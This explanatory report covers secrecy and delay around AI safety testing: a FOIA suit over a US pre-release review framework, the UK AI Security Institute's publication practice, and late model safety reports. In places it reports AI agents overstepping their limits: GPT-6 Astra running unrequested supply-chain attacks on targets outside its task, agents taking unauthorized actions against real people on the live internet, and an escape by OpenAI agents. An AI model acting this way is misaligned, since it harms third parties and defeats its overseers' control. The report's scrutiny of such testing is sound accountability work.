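Protect Democracy filed its suit that day in the federal district court in Washington. It asked for an injunction requiring the agencies to complete a search by September 15 and to hand over the records, along with a *Vaughn index*, by September 30. A Vaughn index, named after a 1973 court case, describes each withheld record and gives the legal ground for withholding it. When Protect Democracy sued, no agency had released anything, but that alone proves little because FOIA's ordinary deadline of 20 working days would not pass until September 4. The stronger complaint was that BIS and Treasury had missed the ten-day deadline.

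On September 15 the two sides filed a joint status report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories. For example, it dropped its demand for the names of all participating companies but still asked for those of the trusted partners. ONCD answered on behalf of all four agencies in a letter on October 30. The agencies had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides reached in September.

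### What the agencies found

The letter came with the index, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes both. The withheld records match the narrowed request as follows.

| Category requested | Records in the index | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the framework | One seven-page document, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31 | 1, 3 and 5 |
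| Documents identifying trusted partners | 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, dated June 25 to September 17 | 1, 3 and 4 |
| Legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE | One seven-page draft of an executive order, dated May 24 | 5 |
| GOLD EAGLE terms given to companies | None | None |

Even without the records, the index confirms that a written framework exists and dates it to the day before the deadline. The framework is only seven pages long, so it is unlikely to describe the tests in much detail. The earliest message to a company about trusted partners is from June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were clearing partners before they had finished the rules. At that time BIS was still restricting Mythos 5, and news of OpenAI's agreement came out a day later. The early messages could concern either company, since Bot Mutiny found nothing in the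 letter about which companies take part or which models the framework covers.

The missing GOLD EAGLE terms are harder to interpret. Companies may have joined without written terms, or the agencies may have failed to find them.

### The four exemptions

*Exemption 1* covers classified national security information. The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, said in another case that the information must meet the criteria of Executive Order 13526, the general rules for classification, and that officials must have properly classified it under that order. ONCD argued that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security".

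This claim is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August that unclassified things need not be broadcast. The official may have been wrong, only part of the document may be classified, or it may have been classified after August 3. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a record even after someone has requested it, but only document by document and under the direction of a senior official. The August briefing doesn't show whether the framework was classified, because company employees can hold security clearances. Still, if disclosure would do grave damage, it is odd that an official described the framework to reporters as unclassified.

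*Exemption 3* covers information that another law protects. The agencies rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to tell the government about digital threats. The act exempts from FOIA the "cyber threat indicators" (such as the technical signs of an attack) and "defensive measures" that companies share under it. The terms of a model review and the names of companies with early access don't obviously belong to either group. The exemption would fit better if the records also described particular vulnerabilities. A Department of Justice list of laws that courts have accepted under Exemption 3 notes that courts sometimes disagree about the same provision.

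Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone else. The agencies apply it to the 28 messages to AI companies.

*Exemption 5* covers internal documents that the government could keep from an opponent in a lawsuit. Under it, the agencies claimed privileges for communications with the president, deliberations before a decision, and advice from lawyers. The draft executive order fits the exemption well because it predates the signed order by nine days and reportedly includes a discussion between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order*, report that the administration withdrew an earlier version of the order when technology executives were already at the White House for the signing. The May 24 draft may therefore come from the rewriting.

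Withholding the draft still leaves a large gap in public knowledge, because the draft is the only record the agencies listed on the framework's legal authority. The signed order refers only to "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" and names no statute that authorizes the review. Without the draft, outsiders can't learn from these records what the government's lawyers thought the legal basis was.

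The finished framework fits Exemption 5 less well. The deliberative process privilege protects officials' discussions before a decision, and officials had announced that this document was final. They had also discussed it with companies outside the government. But they also called it "evolving," which may help the agencies argue that deliberation was continuing.

Agencies have previously claimed Exemption 5 for a document required by an executive order. In *Council on American-Islamic Relations* (Justia), the Department of Homeland Security withheld an entire report on the screening of travelers as a privileged communication to the president. A report that advises a president fits that privilege more naturally than a set of terms for companies does.

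### How customer lists became a ground for secrecy

The 28 messages make up 46 of the 60 withheld pages. Officials wrote them to developers to identify the trusted partners who were cleared to use a covered model before its release. Developers had given ONCD confidential lists of their customers for national security purposes, and the agencies argue that they can't release the messages because the partners' names derive from those lists.

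A developer's customer list would be valuable to a competitor, and developers might stop sharing such lists if FOIA made them public. Publishing the names could also show thieves which organizations hold an unreleased model with strong hacking abilities.

But the messages also record the government's decision about which of a developer's customers could have the model. Exemption 4 protects information that came from the company, which supplied the customers' names, but the decision came from officials. Revealing who was cleared would also reveal some of those names, so a court would have to decide whether the decision can be separated from them.

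The agencies could black out every name in the messages and still release the number of partners, their industries and any conditions on their access. ONCD says the records contain nothing it can reasonably separate and release. The claim is difficult to assess from outside, but it is a strong one to make about 46 pages of correspondence.

Protect Democracy wants the names of the trusted partners partly to check for favoritism. Its request cites *Wall Street Journal* reporting that Trump takes a close personal interest in how much companies donate to his political causes, and raises the concern that money could influence how the government treats AI companies. The request offers no evidence that a donation affected the choice of a trusted partner. An outsider would need the list of partners, among other records, to test that suspicion.

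As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions in the case documents. FOIA requires the agencies to justify each withholding, and the judge can read the records in private before deciding whether they have.

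## The UK AI Security Institute: what it publishes and what it keeps confidential

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) kept publishing findings about American models after CAISI was reportedly told to stop. In August and September 2026, it named OpenAI and Anthropic models that had pursued targets outside their assigned task during its tests. But it depends on developers to provide unreleased models, and in September Anthropic released one without letting the institute test it first.

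### A tester that cannot demand a model

The institute's founding policy paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), says the institute exchanges information with companies voluntarily, is not a regulator and takes no responsibility for decisions to release a model. The paper promised "publicly accountable evaluations" and argued that a state tester was needed because most tests of advanced models took place inside the companies that built them, where no government could verify the results.

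In response to a July 2025 parliamentary question about giving the institute statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark said that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems, at the point where people use them, according to *AI Security Institute* (2025), a page on Parallel Parliament, which republishes parliamentary records.

Without legal powers, the institute can't insist on testing a particular version of a model either. *Safety first?*, from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warns of a "bait-and-switch", in which the model a government tests differs from the one the company later puts into its products.

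### The stated policy

In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, wrote that it aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results and would restrict information that was proprietary, sensitive or related to national security. It would also keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests, for example by training a model on the questions. The policy sets no deadline for publication and does not specify who decides what is sensitive. In a later post, the institute wrote that it could not release all its results because they often contained sensitive material, and that it never endorsed a model as safe.

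AISI tells developers more than it tells the public. It wants enough time before a release to report its findings to the company, which can then strengthen its safeguards against specific attacks. There is good reason to keep those attacks private until the company fixes the weakness, but less reason afterward.

The government sometimes won't say whether a test took place. In January 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was asked whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records his reply that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models it tests, because of "commercial and security sensitivities", but that the institute aims to publish results where possible.

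Ministers have not kept to this rule. In June the government told the House of Lords that the institute was one of a handful of organizations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In October Narayan himself named a Google model that the institute was testing. Both statements advertised the institute's good access, so ministers seem more willing to confirm a test than to admit that one didn't happen.

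### From color names to pooled trends

When the institute published its first round of model results in May 2024, it called the models red, purple, green, blue and yellow. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) reports that several of them answered more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhDs. Several also solved simple hacking challenges meant for high-school students but struggled with university-level ones. The institute said the models came from major labs but did not name the labs or say whether it had tested the latest versions. The number of models is also unclear, because the institute later wrote that it had reported on four, not five. The results showed roughly what the technology could do, but a business could not use them to choose between two products.

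AISI next published results for named models, which let readers connect its findings to specific products. In April 2024 it had agreed with its American counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them. The two institutes published a joint report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and one on OpenAI's o1 in December. They had tested both models before release and published each report within about a month afterward.

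The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* went back to leaving out names, and says it is not meant to "benchmark or compare specific models or developers". It pools two years of tests on more than 30 systems to show how fast capabilities are growing. For example, models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from just over 10 percent in early 2024. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete hacking tasks requiring more than ten years of human experience. The institute withheld the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse.

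Pooling results shows trends well but hides differences between companies. The institute found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. It also compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, one took experts 40 times as much effort to break as the other. Customers would want to know which model was weaker. Some of the tests were up to two years old when the institute published the trends.

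### The 2026 reports on named models

In April 2026 the institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which covers capture-the-flag tasks and simulated multi-step attacks. The Decoder's account, *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, gives a success rate of 73 percent on expert-level tasks. In "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network, Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

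With only ten attempts, a result of 3 in 10 is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The institute also noted that its simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring. Quinn, writing for the news site Digit, stressed that the institute could not determine whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems, which left Anthropic's more alarming claims unproven. The report covers only hacking, so it doesn't show how the model would do on the institute's chemistry and biology tests.

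The UK government used the finding in an open letter to business leaders the week after Anthropic announced Mythos. It wrote that the model was substantially better at attacking computer systems than any other the institute had assessed, and that the institute estimated capabilities were doubling every four months, rather than every eight as previously estimated.

A later report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows how hard it is to compare scores. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 percent of expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview passed 68.6 percent. Mythos's April score of 73 percent would have put it ahead. The institute may have changed the tasks, the token budget or the version of the model between the two Mythos scores. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, too close to Mythos's 3 to show which model is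 better at it.

The report on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed on September 28. The institute had tested a pre-release version in a simulation, with OpenAI's filters against hacking requests turned off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Such attacks reach their victims through software they get from someone else. Nobody had asked GPT-6 Astra for the attack, and its targets were outside the assigned task.

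These figures measure what Astra tends to do as well as what it can do. A model that could carry out the attack every time but usually stuck to its task would also get a low score. The figures don't show how often the public version, with its filters on, would behave this way. The institute published the finding 25 days after OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out, so anyone who started using Astra in its first three weeks did so without this information.

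### The loss of early access in September 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, for approved partners only. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, it had given American testing bodies access but not the British institute, which had never happened before with an Anthropic model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the lack of access in a September letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. He wrote that Anthropic had "made clear" that no organization outside the United States had the model. He also noted that the institute had tested Astra before its release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes his assurance that the institute could still test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps".

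Later in the month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which reportedly also told CAISI to stop publishing. A senior US official said the government wanted to secure US systems before partners got the models, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

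If the policy did cover every new model, the institute may have received early access to Astra because American officials finished their own tests first and then let OpenAI share the model. The policy would then delay British testing without forbidding it, though a long enough delay would leave the institute no time to test before release. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos 5.1 is consistent with this explanation. The Greek news site enikos.gr, in *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, quotes the company as saying that it was working with the US government to extend access to international partners as soon as possible.

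On October 12 Narayan announced that the institute would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg story, presents this as a reversal by Washington. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Narayan credited weeks of talks with the US government and the companies, including a meeting hosted by King Charles at Dumfries House in Scotland.

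It is less clear what the institute got back. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that Narayan named Google's Gemini 4 Argon but did not list all the models under test. Google was not one of the two companies in Politico's report, so testing of Argon doesn't show that Anthropic had handed over Mythos 5.1. The institute could also get access before public release but after an American review. Narayan was cautious about how long the arrangement would last. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

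Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey have proposed that Britain negotiate guarantees of access directly with other governments. These would make testing more secure, but would protect publication only if they also covered the right to report the results.

### Does the need for access discourage criticism?

A company that dislikes a report can refuse to provide its next model, so the institute has a reason to be lenient. Its publications offer some support for this worry. The institute left names out of its comparison of strong and weak safeguards, the one that would most have embarrassed a developer. The government also acknowledges that commercial sensitivity is one of its reasons for withholding information. The Mythos report is weak evidence of the institute's independence, because a finding that a model is unusually good at hacking supports its developer's claim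 to have built something powerful.

A finding that a model misbehaved is a better test, and the institute has published at least two. Besides the Astra report, it disclosed in August what it called an "unsanctioned incident" in its own testing. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking challenge, which was tried with several models, an agent took unauthorized action on the live internet against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest. The disclosure was also awkward for the institute, which was running the test.

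Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 only weeks later. The White House's request is a more likely explanation than retaliation, because the company kept the model from every organization outside the United States. OpenAI let the institute test Astra before release, although those tests may have started before the August report came out. The timing of the Astra report is the best evidence against self-censorship. The institute published it days after news of the White House request, when it had good reason not to annoy either OpenAI or Washington.

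The institute sometimes publishes embarrassing findings about companies it depends on, but outsiders can't see how many it has held back. Before it receives a model, AISI already writes down its planned tests, its scoring rules and the kind of headline claims it expects to make. One remedy would be to publish these plans after each release, so that readers could see which tests were missing from the final report. The institute could still black out the dangerous details.

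### What Parliament and the public can ask for

Members of Parliament can ask ministers written questions, but the answers may contain little, as the "running commentary" reply shows. In 2025 Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, promised to keep both Houses updated on the institute's work, which leaves ministers to choose what the updates include.

Select committees can press harder because they can call for witnesses and documents. They can also hear evidence in private, so the institute could brief members on a sensitive result without publishing it. However, officials give evidence on behalf of their ministers. *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) records that the Business and Trade Committee questioned Narayan on July 8. The committee also asked that month to meet the institute. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained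 on September 7 that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months and that the institute had then offered a date when members would be away. Still, de Zoete put the missing access to Mythos 5.1 on the record in a letter to Byrne.

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan on September 4 about the escape of OpenAI's agents in July. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies are still sufficient or whether the government is considering legal requirements. She said she intended to publish his reply.

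Anyone can also request information under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which applies to the institute because it is part of a government department. The department normally has 20 working days to answer. It can refuse on grounds of national security (section 24), relations with other states (section 27) or commercial interests (section 43), but in each case it must weigh the public interest in disclosure. Section 22A can protect unfinished research that the institute intends to publish. The department can also refuse to confirm or deny whether it holds the information, much as Narayan did in January.

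Section 41 protects information that a public body received from someone else in confidence, and doesn't require the same weighing of the public interest. It would cover a developer's technical documents, but it fits a test score less well because the institute produced the score itself. To withhold a score, the department would probably have to rely on an exemption that requires the weighing. A request for the names and test dates of models that have been public for a year would be harder to refuse than one for the full reports. Someone whose request is refused can ask for an internal review and then complain to the Information Commissioner, who can examine the withheld records and order their release. Either side can appeal the Commissioner's decision to a tribunal.

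## Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models released before their safety reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a safety report. It published the first model card 22 days later, but the card contained no results from tests of dangerous capabilities. Those results appeared after another 12 days. Google explained the delay by calling the release "experimental", although it had given the model to all users of its free service.

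### From release to full report

Kavukcuoglu (2025), the chief technology officer of Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, announced the model in *Gemini 2.5*. He called it Google's most intelligent and wrote that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Transformer, a newsletter about AI, pointed out that the announcement did not contain the word "safety". On April 2 a spokesperson told Fortune that a report was "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that there was still no report a week later.

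Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on April 16. Much of it compares the model with its rivals on benchmarks of mathematics, coding and other skills. For safety, Google reported a few automated checks of whether the model broke the company's content rules. In text conversations, the violation rate was 3.6 percentage points lower than for the older Gemini 1.5 Pro, but Google didn't give the rate for either model. Google also listed tests under its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks such as help with biological weapons, but gave no results from them and wrote that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". The next day, Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that an AI governance expert had called the card "meager" and "worrisome".

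TIME reports that on April 28, 34 days after the release, Google added a 17-page document with details of specific evaluations. On May 9 Google updated the model card again to cover a newer version of the model. The full technical report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), followed in June, about three months after the public first got access.

### What the later card added

Google's framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Google also sets lower alert thresholds to get a warning before a model reaches a critical level. In the May 9 card, Google reported that the March model had not reached any critical level but had reached the alert threshold for the one concerning help with cyberattacks. On tasks that tested whether it could attack computer systems on its own, the model solved 75 of 76 easy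 tasks, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on safeguards.

If these results are right, the delay did not hide a danger that would have called for more safeguards under Google's own rules. But for at least a month, people who defend computer networks didn't know that a free, widely available model had set off a hacking alert, which was information they could have used.

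Google had outside testers examine the model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, but even the fuller card reported only Google's internal tests in this area. Those tests included no open-ended expert assessment of chemistry, which Google left to the outside testers, so readers got no such assessment.

Google may not have had the dangerous-capability results when it released the model. The spokesperson told Fortune that Google had completed "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before the release, but the April card lists these separately from the framework tests. In the May card, Google wrote that its tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. It also removed the April card's statement that the evaluations had taken place "prior to release". Google may therefore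 have released the model based on Gemini 2.0's results and run the hacking tests afterward. If so, it withheld the results for less than 34 days, but it also released a model to the public without fully measuring its hacking ability.

The two cards also give different safety scores for the same model. In April, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro was 12.6 points better than Gemini 1.5 Pro at following instructions while remaining safe. In May, it put the improvement at 4.3 points. The reported reduction in violations in text conversations grew from 3.6 points to 7. Google said it had improved its evaluations, so the new scores were not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. Readers with only the April card could not have known how much the scores depended on the test.

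### What "experimental" meant

According to TIME, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch on April 3 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no safety report because it was an "experimental" release. She said such releases were meant to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it. She also said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card when the model went into production.

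There is a reasonable case for this policy. An early version may change within weeks, and a detailed report on it would soon be out of date. If only a few hundred volunteers have the model, the developer can tell them about its weaknesses directly, and a mistake affects few people.

But Google's release was not limited, because days before Doshi spoke, it had given the model to its hundreds of millions of free users, writing that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". In a footnote to the May card, Google explained that the model it had called "Preview" in April was the same one it now called "Experimental (03-25)". The experimental label meant users should expect rough edges, but the model they tried in March had the same hacking ability and the same gaps in its safeguards as it did once it had a card.

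*Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) notes that Google publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage. Under this policy, a model's report may never appear. Google DeepMind's list of model cards, *Model cards*, has none for Gemini 2.0 Pro because, according to a footnote, Google released it "as an experimental model only".

The same spring, Google wrote in its *Gemini 2.5* update that it was "taking extra time to conduct more frontier safety evaluations" of Deep Think, a mode that lets the model consider several hypotheses before answering. It could have done the same for 2.5 Pro, though that would have given its rivals a few more weeks.

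### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Critics judged the delay mainly against two sets of voluntary commitments that Google had signed. Companies made the first at the White House in July 2023, promising in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports "should include the safety evaluations conducted", including those on dangerous capabilities, "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". Only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" are within scope.

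Gemini 2.5 Pro was very probably within scope, since Google advertised it as leading the field. There is some room to argue about the word "overall", because in Google's own model card it scored 63.8 percent on a software engineering test, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 70.3 percent.

The bigger problem is that the commitment sets no deadline, so a company that publishes a month after release can say that it has published. But the reason given for the reports, in the same paragraph, is that users "should understand the known capabilities and limitations" of the systems they use. A report that arrives after hundreds of millions of people have started using the model serves that purpose badly.

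Sixteen companies, including Google, OpenAI, xAI, the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, agreed to the second set of commitments at a summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The policy archive AGORA keeps a copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies promised to assess a model's risks "before deploying" it and to "publicly report model or system capabilities". They also promised "public transparency" about how they carried out the commitments, except where publishing would increase the danger or reveal business secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. Paragraph VIII requires them to explain "how, if at all, external actors", such as governments, take part in assessing risks.

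The Seoul text has no deadline for reports either, so it is hard to prove that a delay of 22 or 34 days violated it. Google's position was weaker on paragraph VIII. A company can satisfy that paragraph without publishing any scores or using outside testers, as long as it explains what it did. In April, Google did not answer when Fortune asked whether the British or American institute had tested the model. The April 28 update mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

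### The parliamentarians' letter and Google's reply

Members of the UK Parliament raised the matter with the government that summer. The minister Feryal Clark replied on July 7 that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements", according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025).

On August 29 the campaign group PauseAI UK published *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter from 60 parliamentarians to Google DeepMind's chief executive. The signatories included members of the devolved legislatures and both Houses at Westminster. They called the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public." They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timeline for the safety reports on all future models, and say which governments and outside groups test each model, and when.

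The signatories wrote that only a "minimal" card had appeared after a month. That description fits the April 16 card, but they did not mention the dangerous-capability results Google had added by the end of April or the June technical report. Their complaint about outside testers was better founded, because Google still had not named the testers.

Google answered that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". It also named the testers to TIME for the first time, 157 days after the release. They included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, as well as the AI Security Institute, which received the model only after its release. Testing after release can still find weaknesses for the company to fix, but it can't inform the decision to release. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind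 of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) also quotes Google's statement, which did not give the timeline that the letter requested for future reports.

### OpenAI and xAI in 2025

OpenAI released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, in February 2025 and published its safety report 22 days later, according to TIME. Google's first card took just as long. In the meantime, OpenAI disclosed that it rated the underlying model's risk as "medium" and promised a system card, as Bowen and colleagues noted. Users therefore knew OpenAI's conclusion before they could see the evidence, whereas Google provided neither until it updated its card.

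OpenAI decided not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, released that April. According to Nolan, OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. The argument has some support in the White House commitments, which cover only models more powerful than the current frontier, but it leaves the developer to decide whether its own model qualifies. A weaker model can also matter more than a stronger one if it is cheap and many businesses build products on it.

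TIME reported on August 29 that Elon Musk's company xAI had not yet published a safety report for Grok 4, which it released in July. xAI's model card for Grok 4 is dated August 20, so TIME may have missed it, but even that date is several weeks after the release.

### Shorter waits in 2026

Since late 2025 Google has published cards on or close to the day of release. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) linked to the card for Gemini 3 Pro, a flagship model, on the day the model came out. Shao (2026) reported that Google had released four of the smaller Flash models in 106 days, the last on September 2. Counting back 106 days puts the first release on May 19, the same date as its card.

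| Model | Developer | Public release | Wait for the first safety report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research | OpenAI | February 2025 | 22 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | March 25, 2025 | 22 days (34 for dangerous-capability results) |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | April 2025 | No report planned |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | Several weeks |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 18, 2025 | None |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | May 19, 2026 | None |
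| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | Mid-August 2026 | About a day at most |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | September 2, 2026 | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 3, 2026 | None |

The table is a small sample from American companies, so it can't show that the whole industry has improved. The dates also don't show why Google changed. The change followed months of public criticism, but new laws were also beginning to require some developers to publish.

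Google's list of model cards gives only the date of each card's latest update, so it doesn't show when a card was first published. The list dates the Gemini 2.5 Pro card June 27, 2025, which would put the wait between the model's release and its card at 94 days instead of the actual 22. The Gemini 4 Argon card is dated October 13, 2026, and the list doesn't show when its first version appeared. Including the original publication date alongside the latest one would solve this.

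A wait of zero days also refers only to the release clock, so the company may have had the results for much longer.

### Late reports and thin reports

A late report leaves users uninformed for a while, but they may never learn what a thin one omits. Google's April 16 model card was both late and thin, while the April 28 update came later but was much more informative. Nolan compares the first card with Meta's for Llama 4, which AI safety researchers also criticized as brief and lacking detail.

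Bowen and colleagues found thin reporting by companies in both the United States and China on models from 2024 and early 2025. OpenAI's report on o1 was the most complete, with tests from before and after the company added safeguards. Anthropic reported the dangerous capabilities of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models but not how well their safeguards worked, while Google did the reverse for Gemini 1.5. For Llama 3.1, Meta wrote only that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". Alibaba published basic tests of Qwen-2.5 with its safeguards on, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation of R1. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek let people download their models, and users can then remove the safeguards, so results without safeguards are especially important for these models.

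*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the safety frameworks that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

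Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, because AI companies have had far less time than airlines to develop such practices. The grades also measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers company practices more broadly, with 33 indicators in six areas. Stelling and colleagues also found that many frameworks use phrases such as "as appropriate" for important decisions, so outsiders can't determine whether a company has kept its word, which helps explain the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Seoul commitments use the same phrase repeatedly, including for outside evaluations.

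The timeline requested in the letter would have addressed late reports but not sparse ones. A company under pressure to publish on the day of release can comply with a model card that contains little, and a strict deadline might even encourage this. Bowen and colleagues proposed that, at a minimum, a company should disclose whether its model exceeds danger thresholds set in advance. Google could have met that standard with a single sentence on March 25 if it had finished the tests.

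## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra: test results from before public release

Anthropic's staff worked with Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced the model on April 7, 2026, with a system card more than 240 pages long. OpenAI took a day to disclose that its unreleased model Astra might have reached a dangerous level of hacking ability, but it gave no scores for another 25 days. Neither company has published all the dates outsiders need to measure how long it held its results.

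### The Mythos Preview timeline

Early signs during training suggested that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. Anthropic worried that the model might damage the company's own computer systems, so for the first time it spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behavior before widespread use by staff. That use began on February 24, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Event |
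|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic's staff begin using an early version |
| March, day uncertain | An error on Anthropic's website reveals that the model exists |
| March, days unknown | METR tests an early version |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces the model and publishes its system card |
| May 8 | METR publishes its result |

The public first heard of the model by accident, through a leak from a misconfigured website. Before announcing the model, Anthropic also let several outside groups, including government organizations, test it. They looked at hacking, weapons, manipulation and the risk of losing control of the model.

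Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public, mainly because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Instead, a program called Project Glasswing gave organizations that maintain important software access to the model for defensive work only. Anthropic said its safety policy had not required this decision.

METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon, here the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* puts the estimate at 16 hours or longer, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 8.5 hours to 55. METR considered measurements in that range unstable because only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more.

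By May 8, METR's figure also described an old version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* distinguishes an early internal version from a "much stronger" one that Glasswing partners received in April, and suggests that confusion between the two helps explain why some people thought Mythos Preview was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. METR's figure therefore probably understates the capabilities of the version the partners had.

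### The Astra timeline

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Unknown | OpenAI's staff begin using Astra |
| August 6 | OpenAI concludes that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level of hacking ability |
| August 7 | OpenAI publishes that conclusion |
| September 1 | OpenAI rates Astra as Critical and publishes its first scores |
| September 3 | OpenAI publishes the system card and starts the rollout |

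OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations, and paying ChatGPT customers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

It is hard to tell even roughly when OpenAI began using Astra internally. OpenAI wrote on August 7 that it was pausing "internal activities involving Astra" that did not meet its new security rules, but these could equally have been training runs and tests or daily work by staff. In the system card, OpenAI describes a period of restricted use before Astra became more widely available inside the company as a coding agent, but gives no date.

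The three clocks from the first section give the following delays.

| Clock | Mythos Preview: system card | Mythos Preview: METR's result | Astra: system card |
|---|---|---|---|
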